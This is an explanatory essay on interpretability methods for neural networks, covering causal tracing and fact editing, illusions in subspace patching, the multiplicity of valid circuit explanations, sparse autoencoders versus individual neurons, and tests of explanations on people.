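If an intervention shows where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to change it. ROME, a method for editing facts, relies on this idea and locates facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Researchers then copy activations from the normal run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, to see which layers restore the answer.

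In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing results predict where editing works, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. For each of nine layers, they measured how much of the lost probability came back when tracing restored that layer, and how well ROME could make the model give a chosen false answer by editing it. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the two measures was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

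Tracing was hardly more useful for erasing or strengthening a fact than for replacing it. It helped most in an artificial task that used the same noisy inputs as tracing, but even there it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

The correlation may be low partly because success hardly varied. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But if an edit works almost anywhere, its success in one layer is poor evidence that the model stored the fact there. Researchers had often used edits as exactly this kind of evidence. In the toy network, an engineer could raise the score of "not good" from −1 to 0 by connecting h3 to the output with a weight of 1, even though h3 had no part in producing the −1. (The edit would also raise the score of "not" from 0 to 1.)

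Hase and colleagues think causal tracing addresses where a model carries information, which is a different question from where best to intervene to change the model's output. They did not conclude that the method is wrong.

### A pathway that opens only during the experiment

Instead of patching a whole activation, researchers often patch only the part of it that lies along one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, b is the activation in the current run and a is the activation from another input, then

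patched activation = b + [(a − b) · v] v

Distributed alignment search uses training to find the direction v that, when patched, changes the model's output in the way a hypothesis predicts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that replacing an activation's component along a direction v with its value from another input can succeed for a misleading reason. Suppose v mixes two directions. Activations along the first, the disconnected direction, differ between the two inputs but have no effect on the output. Activations along the second, the dormant direction, would affect the output if they changed, but they are the same for both inputs. Patching either direction alone therefore leaves the output unchanged. Patching along v uses the difference in the disconnected direction to change the activation along the dormant one, which alters the output.

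This can happen in the toy network. The text "not" and the empty text both score 0, and their activations differ only in h3, which isn't connected to the output. Patching h2, h3 or both from "not" into the empty text therefore leaves the score at 0. But patching along the diagonal between h2 and h3 sets both units to 0.5, and the score falls to −0.5. An analyst who expected "not" to lower the score might take this as confirmation, although adding "not" to an empty text normally doesn't change the score.

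Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. According to the earlier circuit analysis, some heads pass on the position of the repeated name and later heads use it, while the layer of units between them contributes little. The team trained one direction in that layer and another in the residual stream, which carries the signal to the later heads. They measured how much patching along each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

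| What they patched | In the layer of units | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the layer of units, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. When the team replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction there, with an even stronger effect. This makes it hard to believe that the search had found something the layer had learned.

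The same problem affects edits to facts. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit is often nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edits failed almost completely. This may explain the results of Hase and colleagues, since an edit could open a new pathway through a layer that never held the fact.

### Is the dormant pathway an illusion?

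Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), they pointed out that a good direction will usually have a disconnected part too, because a network's activations can vary in ways that don't affect the next layer. They illustrated this with a tiny network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. The third unit carries the signal, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output to 5. When they removed the disconnected part of this direction, the output was only 1.8, so the test would have rejected the right answer.

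Removing part of a direction shortens it, and that figure depends on whether we then restore its length to 1. If we do, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again, but the misleading direction, a mixture of the first two units, also gives 5. Either way, the test can't pick out the right direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues had themselves called the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions.

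Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. Patching the direction in the layer of units made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, while their own work had typically produced much higher figures, such as about 85% in one study. They therefore interpreted the result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a patch that removes nearly half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself, because several components often share a signal.

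Patching the whole layer is a simpler check because it doesn't require dividing a direction into parts, and in GPT-2 it did not reproduce the effect. Researchers still disagree about whether an explanation should include a pathway that a model could use but normally doesn't. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-documented case of such a pathway as an interesting discovery about the network's causal structure. Someone who wants to predict the effects of edits has good reason to agree, but someone who wants to know how the model chose "Mary" would be wrong to include the pathway.

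### Counting the explanations that pass

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to search exhaustively for rival explanations. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

The researchers first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the interpretations of its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

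They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that matched them. They tested each match using interchange intervention accuracy, which compares the effects of matching changes to the algorithm and the network. They found 159 ways to place an algorithm in the network with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

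These totals overstate how many different theories remain, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations separately even if they differ only in which units they assign to the same algorithm. They also judged the circuits by how well each reproduced the outputs, a weaker test than many circuit researchers now use. The 159 placements passed a test based on interventions, so they are a more serious problem for those researchers. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the candidates to one either.

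It isn't clear how far the result extends to large models. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each, though the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. A language model learns a huge number of tasks, which might rule out many alternative explanations, but researchers can't list all the circuits in a model of that size. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why.

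### When the mapping does the work

To compare an algorithm with a network, researchers need a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. In recent work they usually recode a layer's activations, swap the part that is supposed to hold one variable, and undo the recoding. Most studies allow only linear recodings, such as rotations, although the theory of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

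Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is empty without some such restriction. Any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that some setting of each layer can produce each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. (The set of possible inputs must also be countable, as it is for text.)

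The toy network meets these conditions. The sign-flipping rule, s = p(1 − 2n), failed when we paired its sign with h3, but it passes if we recode the activations. We can recode them as the pair (p, n) because each of the four texts produces a different set of activations. To test the rule, we run "good", which is (1, 0), and replace its n with the 1 from "not good" to get (1, 1). We then convert this pair back into activations. They are the activations for "not good", so the network outputs −1, as the rule predicts. All 16 interchange interventions succeed with this recoding.

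The recoding doesn't change the network. It identifies which text produced the activations and supplies the activations of whichever text the rule specifies. Linear recodings can't do this, because a linear patch that doesn't change the output in the 12 cases where the rule predicts no change also can't change it in the other four, where the rule predicts a change.

The theorem only shows that a suitable mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find such mappings by training. They used the task with two names and language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With non-linear mappings, it matched models of every size perfectly, even when their weights were random. The theorem does not cover the models with random weights, since they can't do the task.

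The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. The most complex mapping gave near-perfect scores throughout training, whereas the scores for linear mappings rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. This is some evidence that the linear mappings' scores reflected what the model had learned, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have performed part of the task themselves.

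The non-linear mappings also had limits. They scored poorly when the test sentences contained names that did not appear in training. In a separate task of comparing pairs of vectors, they failed to match one of the three algorithms. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to the older dispute about how complex a probe should be.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

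*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a paper from Méloux's group, argues that interpretability has the same problem in a more serious form. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps hardly change when a network's weights are randomised. Researchers have since used probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction to get plausible results from random networks. The paper therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a measure of uncertainty and a test against a stated alternative.

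The simplest alternative is that the same method would do just as well on a random network. To test this, researchers apply it to B randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With only 20 copies, p can be as low as 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test doesn't have to take much compute.

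The paper reports three such tests with probes, each using 100 randomised copies:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies.
- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better.
- For the locations of places, probes on Pythia-160m could already explain about 45% of the variation in coordinates from the word representations that enter the first layer. Passing these through random layers reduced the figure to about 38%. The trained layers did better than that, and the difference was clear by the final layers.

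Unlike a dead salmon, however, a random network still passes on information about the words it receives, and the words of a film review reveal a lot about its sentiment. A probe that succeeds on a random copy has correctly detected this information, but it would be a mistake to credit the model's training for it. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks help avoid a similar mistake, which is crediting the model for what the probe has learned. The paper makes this point about parts of speech and recommends other comparisons for other questions, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained model.

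Comparing two explanations with random networks doesn't show which is better if both do better than chance. The paper gives two reasons for such ties. Methods that only observe a network often leave too many models that fit the data, and limiting the form of the explanation can help. Interventions can leave ties because a network may have several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. The remedy for this is more varied experiments.

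Experiments can fail to single out one explanation even in a very small network. For example, a network might copy its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and output 1 if either unit is 1. If researchers test a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero, then A alone, B alone, and A and B together all reproduce the network's output exactly. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B, and no rule that treats the two units alike can break it.

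Now suppose they set A to 1 while X is 0. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B ignores A and predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A, so only the circuit with both A and B remains. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used would also have revealed the error.

When candidate explanations have to fit the results perfectly, another experiment can rule out candidates but cannot add any. But in this example, everyone knew in advance which units to change. In a large model, the alternative pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and the main difficulty is finding an intervention that separates them.

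### Three replies and the experiments that would test them

One reply is to restrict the mappings. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear mappings if there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant property linearly. This rules out the trick that rescued the sign-flipping rule, but it relies on an assumption about the network, and there is growing evidence that networks store some properties in other ways. Researchers can test a restriction by fitting the mapping on some names and testing it on others, then doing the same with an untrained model. If this succeeds on new names only in the trained model, that is good evidence that the mapping describes something the model learned. If the untrained model does as well, the restriction is too loose.

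Another reply is to accept that the evidence often supports a class of explanations and to report the whole class. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing the activations in one layer changes how often it refuses, researchers can conclude that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new attempts to get around the model's refusals.

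Whether two explanations belong to the same class depends on which experiments are available. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Before anyone intervened on A and B separately, researchers reporting honestly would have said that either pathway was enough.

Reporting a class of explanations is less satisfying when it has thousands of members, as it would for the XOR network. The list may still be useful if every explanation on it implies the same answer to the question someone cares about, such as whether removing a certain unit will stop a behaviour. If the answers differ, picking one explanation would be a guess.

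The third reply is that several explanations can be true at once. Wu and colleagues point out that a computation such as x − x + x copies x in two different ways, so two descriptions of it can both be right. Explanations can also differ in detail. In the toy network, h1 detects "good" without "not" and h2 detects both words together, but h1 and h2 also jointly encode the final score. Both accounts pass every interchange intervention, and the second follows from the first.

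This reply works when one explanation summarises another, but Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases from their study by comparing only explanations at the same level of detail. It also fails if two explanations predict different outputs for the same intervention, since at most one of them can be right. Researchers can check for such conflicts by listing the interventions that both explanations cover and running those on which the predictions differ.

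The XOR networks would be a good place to compare the three replies. Researchers could test the 159 perfect placements on a much wider range of interventions, including changes to several units at once and values that never occur in normal use. If only one placement passed, the original problem would have been too few experiments. If many passed and agreed on every result, researchers could reasonably treat them as equivalent. If the placements that passed changed with the type of mapping allowed, the explanation would depend largely on which mappings researchers chose to allow.

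Such a search is impossible in a large model, but researchers can still test explanations on interventions that they did not use to develop them. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) estimates the effects of a model's components from one set of interventions and uses them to predict the results of another. It starts by adding up the separate effects, and includes interactions between components only if the sum predicts badly. In the "Mary" and "John" circuit of GPT-2 small, it had to include an interaction between the heads that copy the right name and those that suppress it. In a test of refusal in the larger model Qwen-2.5-7B, the simple sum explained 98.3% of the variation in new results after a small correction, and adding interactions between pairs of components did not detectably improve the predictions.

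This procedure can therefore reject the claim that components act independently in one case and support it in another. However, Erramilli has to choose the components before taking any measurements, so good predictions don't show that heads, units or directions were the right parts to study.

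## Which parts an explanation should be built from

The network's own neurons are the most obvious parts to build an explanation from. Another option is a dictionary of features (in the circuit researchers' sense) that a second network learns from the activations. A third is a set of concepts that people choose, as in most concept-based methods.

A network computes with its neurons, so an explanation in terms of neurons doesn't depend on how well another model imitates the network. But for years many circuit researchers believed that most neurons made no sense individually, so they turned to learned dictionaries. In October 2026, one of the people who had helped spread this belief publicly gave it up. The argument that followed is about both how networks work and what it means to have understood one.

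### Three properties in two neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Olah and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* that it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They concluded that these had no subtle property in common, because the images they synthesised to excite the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

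The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction across several neurons, and these directions are not at right angles to each other (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*).

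For example, two neurons can hold three properties if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a property, a later neuron multiplies each of the two activations by the matching component of that property's direction, adds the results and applies ReLU. If only A is present, the sums for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns the negative ones into 0, so all three readings are correct. If A and B are both present, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0. The arrangement therefore works well only for properties that rarely occur together. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that small networks learn arrangements like this when the properties are rare enough.

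The first neuron is positive for A and negative for both B and C, while the second is zero for A and has opposite signs for B and C, so anyone who studied them one at a time would be puzzled. If a large network represented millions of properties this way, researchers would have to find the directions before they could explain anything.

### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions automatically. In its simplest form, it turns a layer's activations h into a long list of entries f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

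f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Df

Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one entry, and every column has length 1. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise the following loss, averaged over many inputs:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises active entries. A larger λ gives a sparser description that rebuilds the activations less accurately.

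Dictionary entries have no names, and there may be millions of them, so researchers usually have a language model label them. The model reads passages in which an entry was strongly active and writes a short description. Another model then uses the description to predict where the entry will be active in other passages, and its accuracy is the label's score. The score measures how well the label predicts when an entry is active, but not how well it describes the entry's effect on the output of the model being studied.

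The toy sentiment network shows how the penalty affects the result. Its hidden units give (1, 0, 0) for "good", (0, 0, 1) for "not", (0, 1, 1) for "not good" and zeros for a text with neither word. A dictionary with one entry per unit rebuilds all of these perfectly, and its active entries add up to 4 over the four texts, because "not good" needs two of them. The following dictionary also rebuilds them perfectly, but its entries add up to only 3.41:

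| Direction | Active for | Value | Contribution to s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | "good" | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | "not" | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0.71, 0.71) | "not good" | 1.41 | −1 |

No dictionary of this form can rebuild the activations perfectly with a lower total, so training with a small λ should favour this one. Each entry would get a flawless label, and the contributions give the right score for every text. But the last entry merges h2, which produces the −1, with h3, which has no effect. The dictionary also no longer has an entry for "not" in general, although the network has a unit for it.

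### The evidence for dictionaries, and a test on random networks

The main early evidence for dictionaries came from *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2023. They had a person score neurons and dictionary entries from a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14, based on how clear and consistent their meaning was. The median dictionary entry scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

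The method soon worked on much larger models. In 2024 the same team trained a dictionary of 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet. One entry was active for the name of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of the bridge. When the team set this entry to a high value, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This is much better evidence than a readable label because it shows that the entry affects what the model writes.

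The dictionaries were far from complete, however. Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but only about 60% of them had their own dictionary entry. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a model predicts text without what the dictionaries leave out. With one layer's activations replaced by a good dictionary's reconstruction, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Studying a circuit means replacing activations at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. Bushnaq thought many people had missed the problem because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small.

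In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues raised a different doubt by training sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Across model sizes and layers, automatic labels scored about as well on the resulting dictionary entries as on entries from trained models, and the usual measures of dictionary quality were also broadly similar.

Two reasons have been suggested for why a random network can produce readable entries. Text may already have a structure like superposition, with many properties that are each rare, and the network may preserve it. Alternatively, the network may amplify or create such structure. In either case, a readable entry can provide information about the text without revealing anything about what the model learned.

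The experiment by Heap and colleagues undermines the argument that a dictionary must have found the model's real parts because people can read its entries, and the same objection applies to readable neurons. They still thought that some entries in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but that average scores often can't show whether a particular dictionary has found any. A random network also could not have produced the Golden Gate Bridge result, because it can't write about anything.

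### A second look at cats and cars

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at Goodfire, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread its best examples of superposition. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its main claim a working hypothesis.

Nick Cammarata now thinks that neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a detailed Chinese account of his essay, explains how the earlier analysis may have gone wrong. The technique for synthesising an image that excites a neuron takes shortcuts, and the training photographs contained many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the synthesised images where they did not belong. Cammarata's team made the synthesis stay closer to the way real images activate the network, and also looked at what suppresses the neuron. Pointed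 fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat excited it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it.

This is a good explanation by the standards Olah and colleagues set in 2020. It accounts for the responses to both cats and cars, and it predicts responses to other things. Anyone with the model can check those predictions.

The other classic example was a circuit in which a car detector seemed to pass its signal to a group of dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah had thought the network was storing information about the car in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. According to Leiphone, the team now thinks that these neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. Cammarata also points out that no later neuron reads the combination that was supposed to encode the car, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

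Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata attributes this to the network's architecture, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret after adding improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn, with the same model size and training data. Versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different types.

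In a more extreme test that Leiphone describes, Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Each of the ten neurons had a clear but broader function, whereas superposition seems to predict that each would have a mix of unrelated functions. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had detected curves at different angles. The team also trained a sparse autoencoder, and its entries responded to a range of things several times wider than the neurons did.

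These results count strongly against the idea that a network short of neurons will always use the same neurons for unrelated things. But curves are a difficult case for superposition, because they appear in almost every photograph, often several at once, and the triangle of A, B and C works only when properties rarely occur together. A better test would reduce the number of neurons in a layer that represents many rare things, such as the names of people and places in a language model.

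### When is a neuron readable?

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His claim is based on newer, preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in this model can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In these audits, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

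Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata argues that a neuron grows during training the way a branch puts out smaller branches, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but Cammarata counts the later responses as offshoots of one job. The classification also depends on how many weak activations an analyst includes. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

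Cammarata says that the percentages depend on these choices and should not be taken as precise. He included them partly because early readers felt lost without a number. He thinks the reasons things share a neuron matter more.

That is a reasonable priority, but it makes the claim harder to test, because an analyst can connect almost any two things with enough steps. In Leiphone's example, a neuron that responds to rapeseed flowers comes to respond to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. This story is well supported if the team watched the neuron acquire these responses in that order, but much less so if an analyst made it up afterwards. Researchers could check for this by giving analysts real neurons mixed with artificial ones, made by combining the responses of unrelated neurons, and seeing whether the analysts find convincing stories only for the real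 ones.

A high share of readable poles doesn't rule out superposition. In the triangle example, the first neuron's positive pole has one job (A), and its negative pole has two. The second neuron's poles have one job each (B and C). An audit of the poles would therefore find that three of the four have one job, even though the layer is in superposition by design. But packing millions of unrelated properties into a layer should leave far more than 2–4% of poles without a clear job.

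Goodfire published more systematic tests in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model, and a judge model used them to tell passages where a neuron would fire from random text. The judge was right 95% of the time, but this test is fairly easy, since a vague description like "American places" would often be enough. In a harder test, the team removed a neuron and replaced it with values simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired. The team also wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

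Tigges and colleagues make a more cautious claim than the title of Cammarata's essay does. They found that most neurons have either a single role or one role that matters far more than the others, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, asked what a neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire. They found that a neuron that looks polysemantic from its inputs can have a clear effect on the output. For example, one neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for St John. An automatic description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1%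 of the time or less.

### Why the critics were not persuaded

The essay drew enthusiastic reactions, and one researcher called it a major moment in the history of science. Others thought it changed little. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's article on the dispute, reports three objections:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University thought that the essay amounted to little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier.
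- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. Nanda had already become less hopeful about complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Nanda, Lewis Smith and other members of their team described moving away from ambitious reverse engineering.

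The first objection was fairer in October than it is now. The essay relied heavily on preliminary audits and Cammarata's experience, but Tigges and colleagues have since tested whether descriptions predict what neurons do, and Shone and Dunlap found support for a similar view at another company. Hilton's objection is harder to answer with more evidence of this kind, because it concerns how much of a model the readable neurons explain.

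### Ninety per cent of what?

In the toy network, every neuron is perfectly readable: h1 detects "good" without "not", h2 detects "not good", and h3 detects "not". By Cammarata's count, the network is 100% understood. But someone who knew only these three descriptions could not work out any of its scores. They would also need to know that the output adds h1, subtracts h2 and ignores h3. If we count explained connections to the output instead, we have explained nothing. Both counts are correct, and people who use different ones could agree on every fact about the network.

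Tigges and colleagues found that they could remove the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied while the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that an explanation can ignore most neurons on any one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

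So larger models become cleaner as measured by the share of neurons, but harder to explain as measured by the number. The number matters more to someone who has to follow a computation from beginning to end. Among 286,000 neurons there are about 41 billion pairs. If an explanation had to cover how each pair interacts, researchers who had worked out four million interactions would have done about 0.01% of the job, even with a perfect description of every neuron. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could then both be right about the same model.

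Cammarata's supporters can reply that most of those interactions are probably negligible. The research group Transluce provided some evidence for this in 2025 by showing that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful. But the 92.2% figure makes the model look simpler than it is. It comes from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, and Tigges and colleagues left one always-active group untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, instead of 7.8%, when that group is included.

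A 2.9% rise in the loss may not be small either, for the reasons Bushnaq gave about dictionaries. A slight rise can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute, and a description that misses many of a model's abilities may raise the average loss only a little if each ability is rarely needed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a related problem. People want interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unusual situations, but researchers judge neurons on the texts they happen to examine. A neuron that is readable on ordinary text might do something else in those situations.

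Some of the disagreement is still about facts. Cammarata acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much depends on combinations of neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. If descriptions of single neurons and their connections were enough to predict what happens when many neurons change together, neurons would be a good basis for explanations. If those predictions failed and a dictionary's succeeded, there would be a reason other than readability to prefer the dictionary.

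Neurons also make up only part of a transformer. Attention heads and the residual stream need separate descriptions, and a model's features need not line up with single numbers in the residual stream. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that researchers will use different tools for neurons, attention and the residual stream. To explain a computation that runs through all three, researchers would then have to combine several kinds of parts and show that the descriptions fit together where the computation passes from one kind to another.

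## Whether an explanation has to be useful

A complete trace of a computation through a model's neurons, attention heads and residual stream might still be of no use to a doctor or a bank customer. Many researchers in explainable AI would say that an explanation succeeds only when it helps a person do something better. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind would ask whether the explanation solves a problem in AI safety that simpler methods can't. People who want to reverse engineer whole networks treat understanding as the goal and expect the uses to follow.

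### Testing explanations on people

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguished transparency (how a model works) from post-hoc explanations (whatever else people can learn from it). One form of transparency is simulatability, which means a person can take in the whole model and work out its output. This depends on the model's size as well as its type, since a weighted sum with thousands of terms is harder to follow than a very small neural network. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output.

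Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted such tests into three levels:

- Application-grounded tests use real experts and real tasks, such as doctors diagnosing patients. The explanations have to compete with ones that people have written.
- Human-grounded tests use simplified tasks that anyone can do. Participants might predict a model's output from an explanation, or say what would have to change in the input to get a different output.
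- Functionally grounded tests involve no people. A measurable property, such as the number of terms in a formula, stands in for quality, ideally after experiments with people have shown that it matters.

A human-grounded test could compare two explanations of the toy sentiment network's score of −1 for "not good". One group sees the Shapley values, which are 0 for "good" and −1 for "not". Another sees the rule that "good" is worth 1 and "not" flips the sign. Both groups are then asked how the score would change if "good" were deleted. The first group would probably say that it wouldn't change, whereas the second could work out that it would rise to 0. The rule would do better on this test, even though patching h3 showed that the network doesn't compute its answer that way.

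Tim Miller's 2019 review of research in philosophy and psychology helps explain the appeal of such rules. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they want one or two causes chosen to suit what they already know. By that standard, "because of the 'not'" is a better answer than the arithmetic of h1 and h2.

But an explanation that people can follow may not help them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either few or many facts about each apartment, and participants saw either its workings or only its predictions. Those who saw the workings of the simpler model were better at predicting its outputs. They did not follow its advice more closely, however, and seeing a model's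 workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. Success on a simplified task, such as predicting a model's outputs, is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help people with the real task.

Tests on people also can't replace tests of faithfulness, because an explanation can improve decisions without describing the model at all, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights showed. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept, however, that faithfulness may be unnecessary if someone only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

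### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that developers should build models people can understand instead of explaining black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so if the black box is still needed, the explanation must be wrong somewhere.

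A company that needs only the toy network's four scores could replace the network with the sign-flipping rule. The rule would be a perfect replacement, and nobody would have to ask whether it is faithful to the network.

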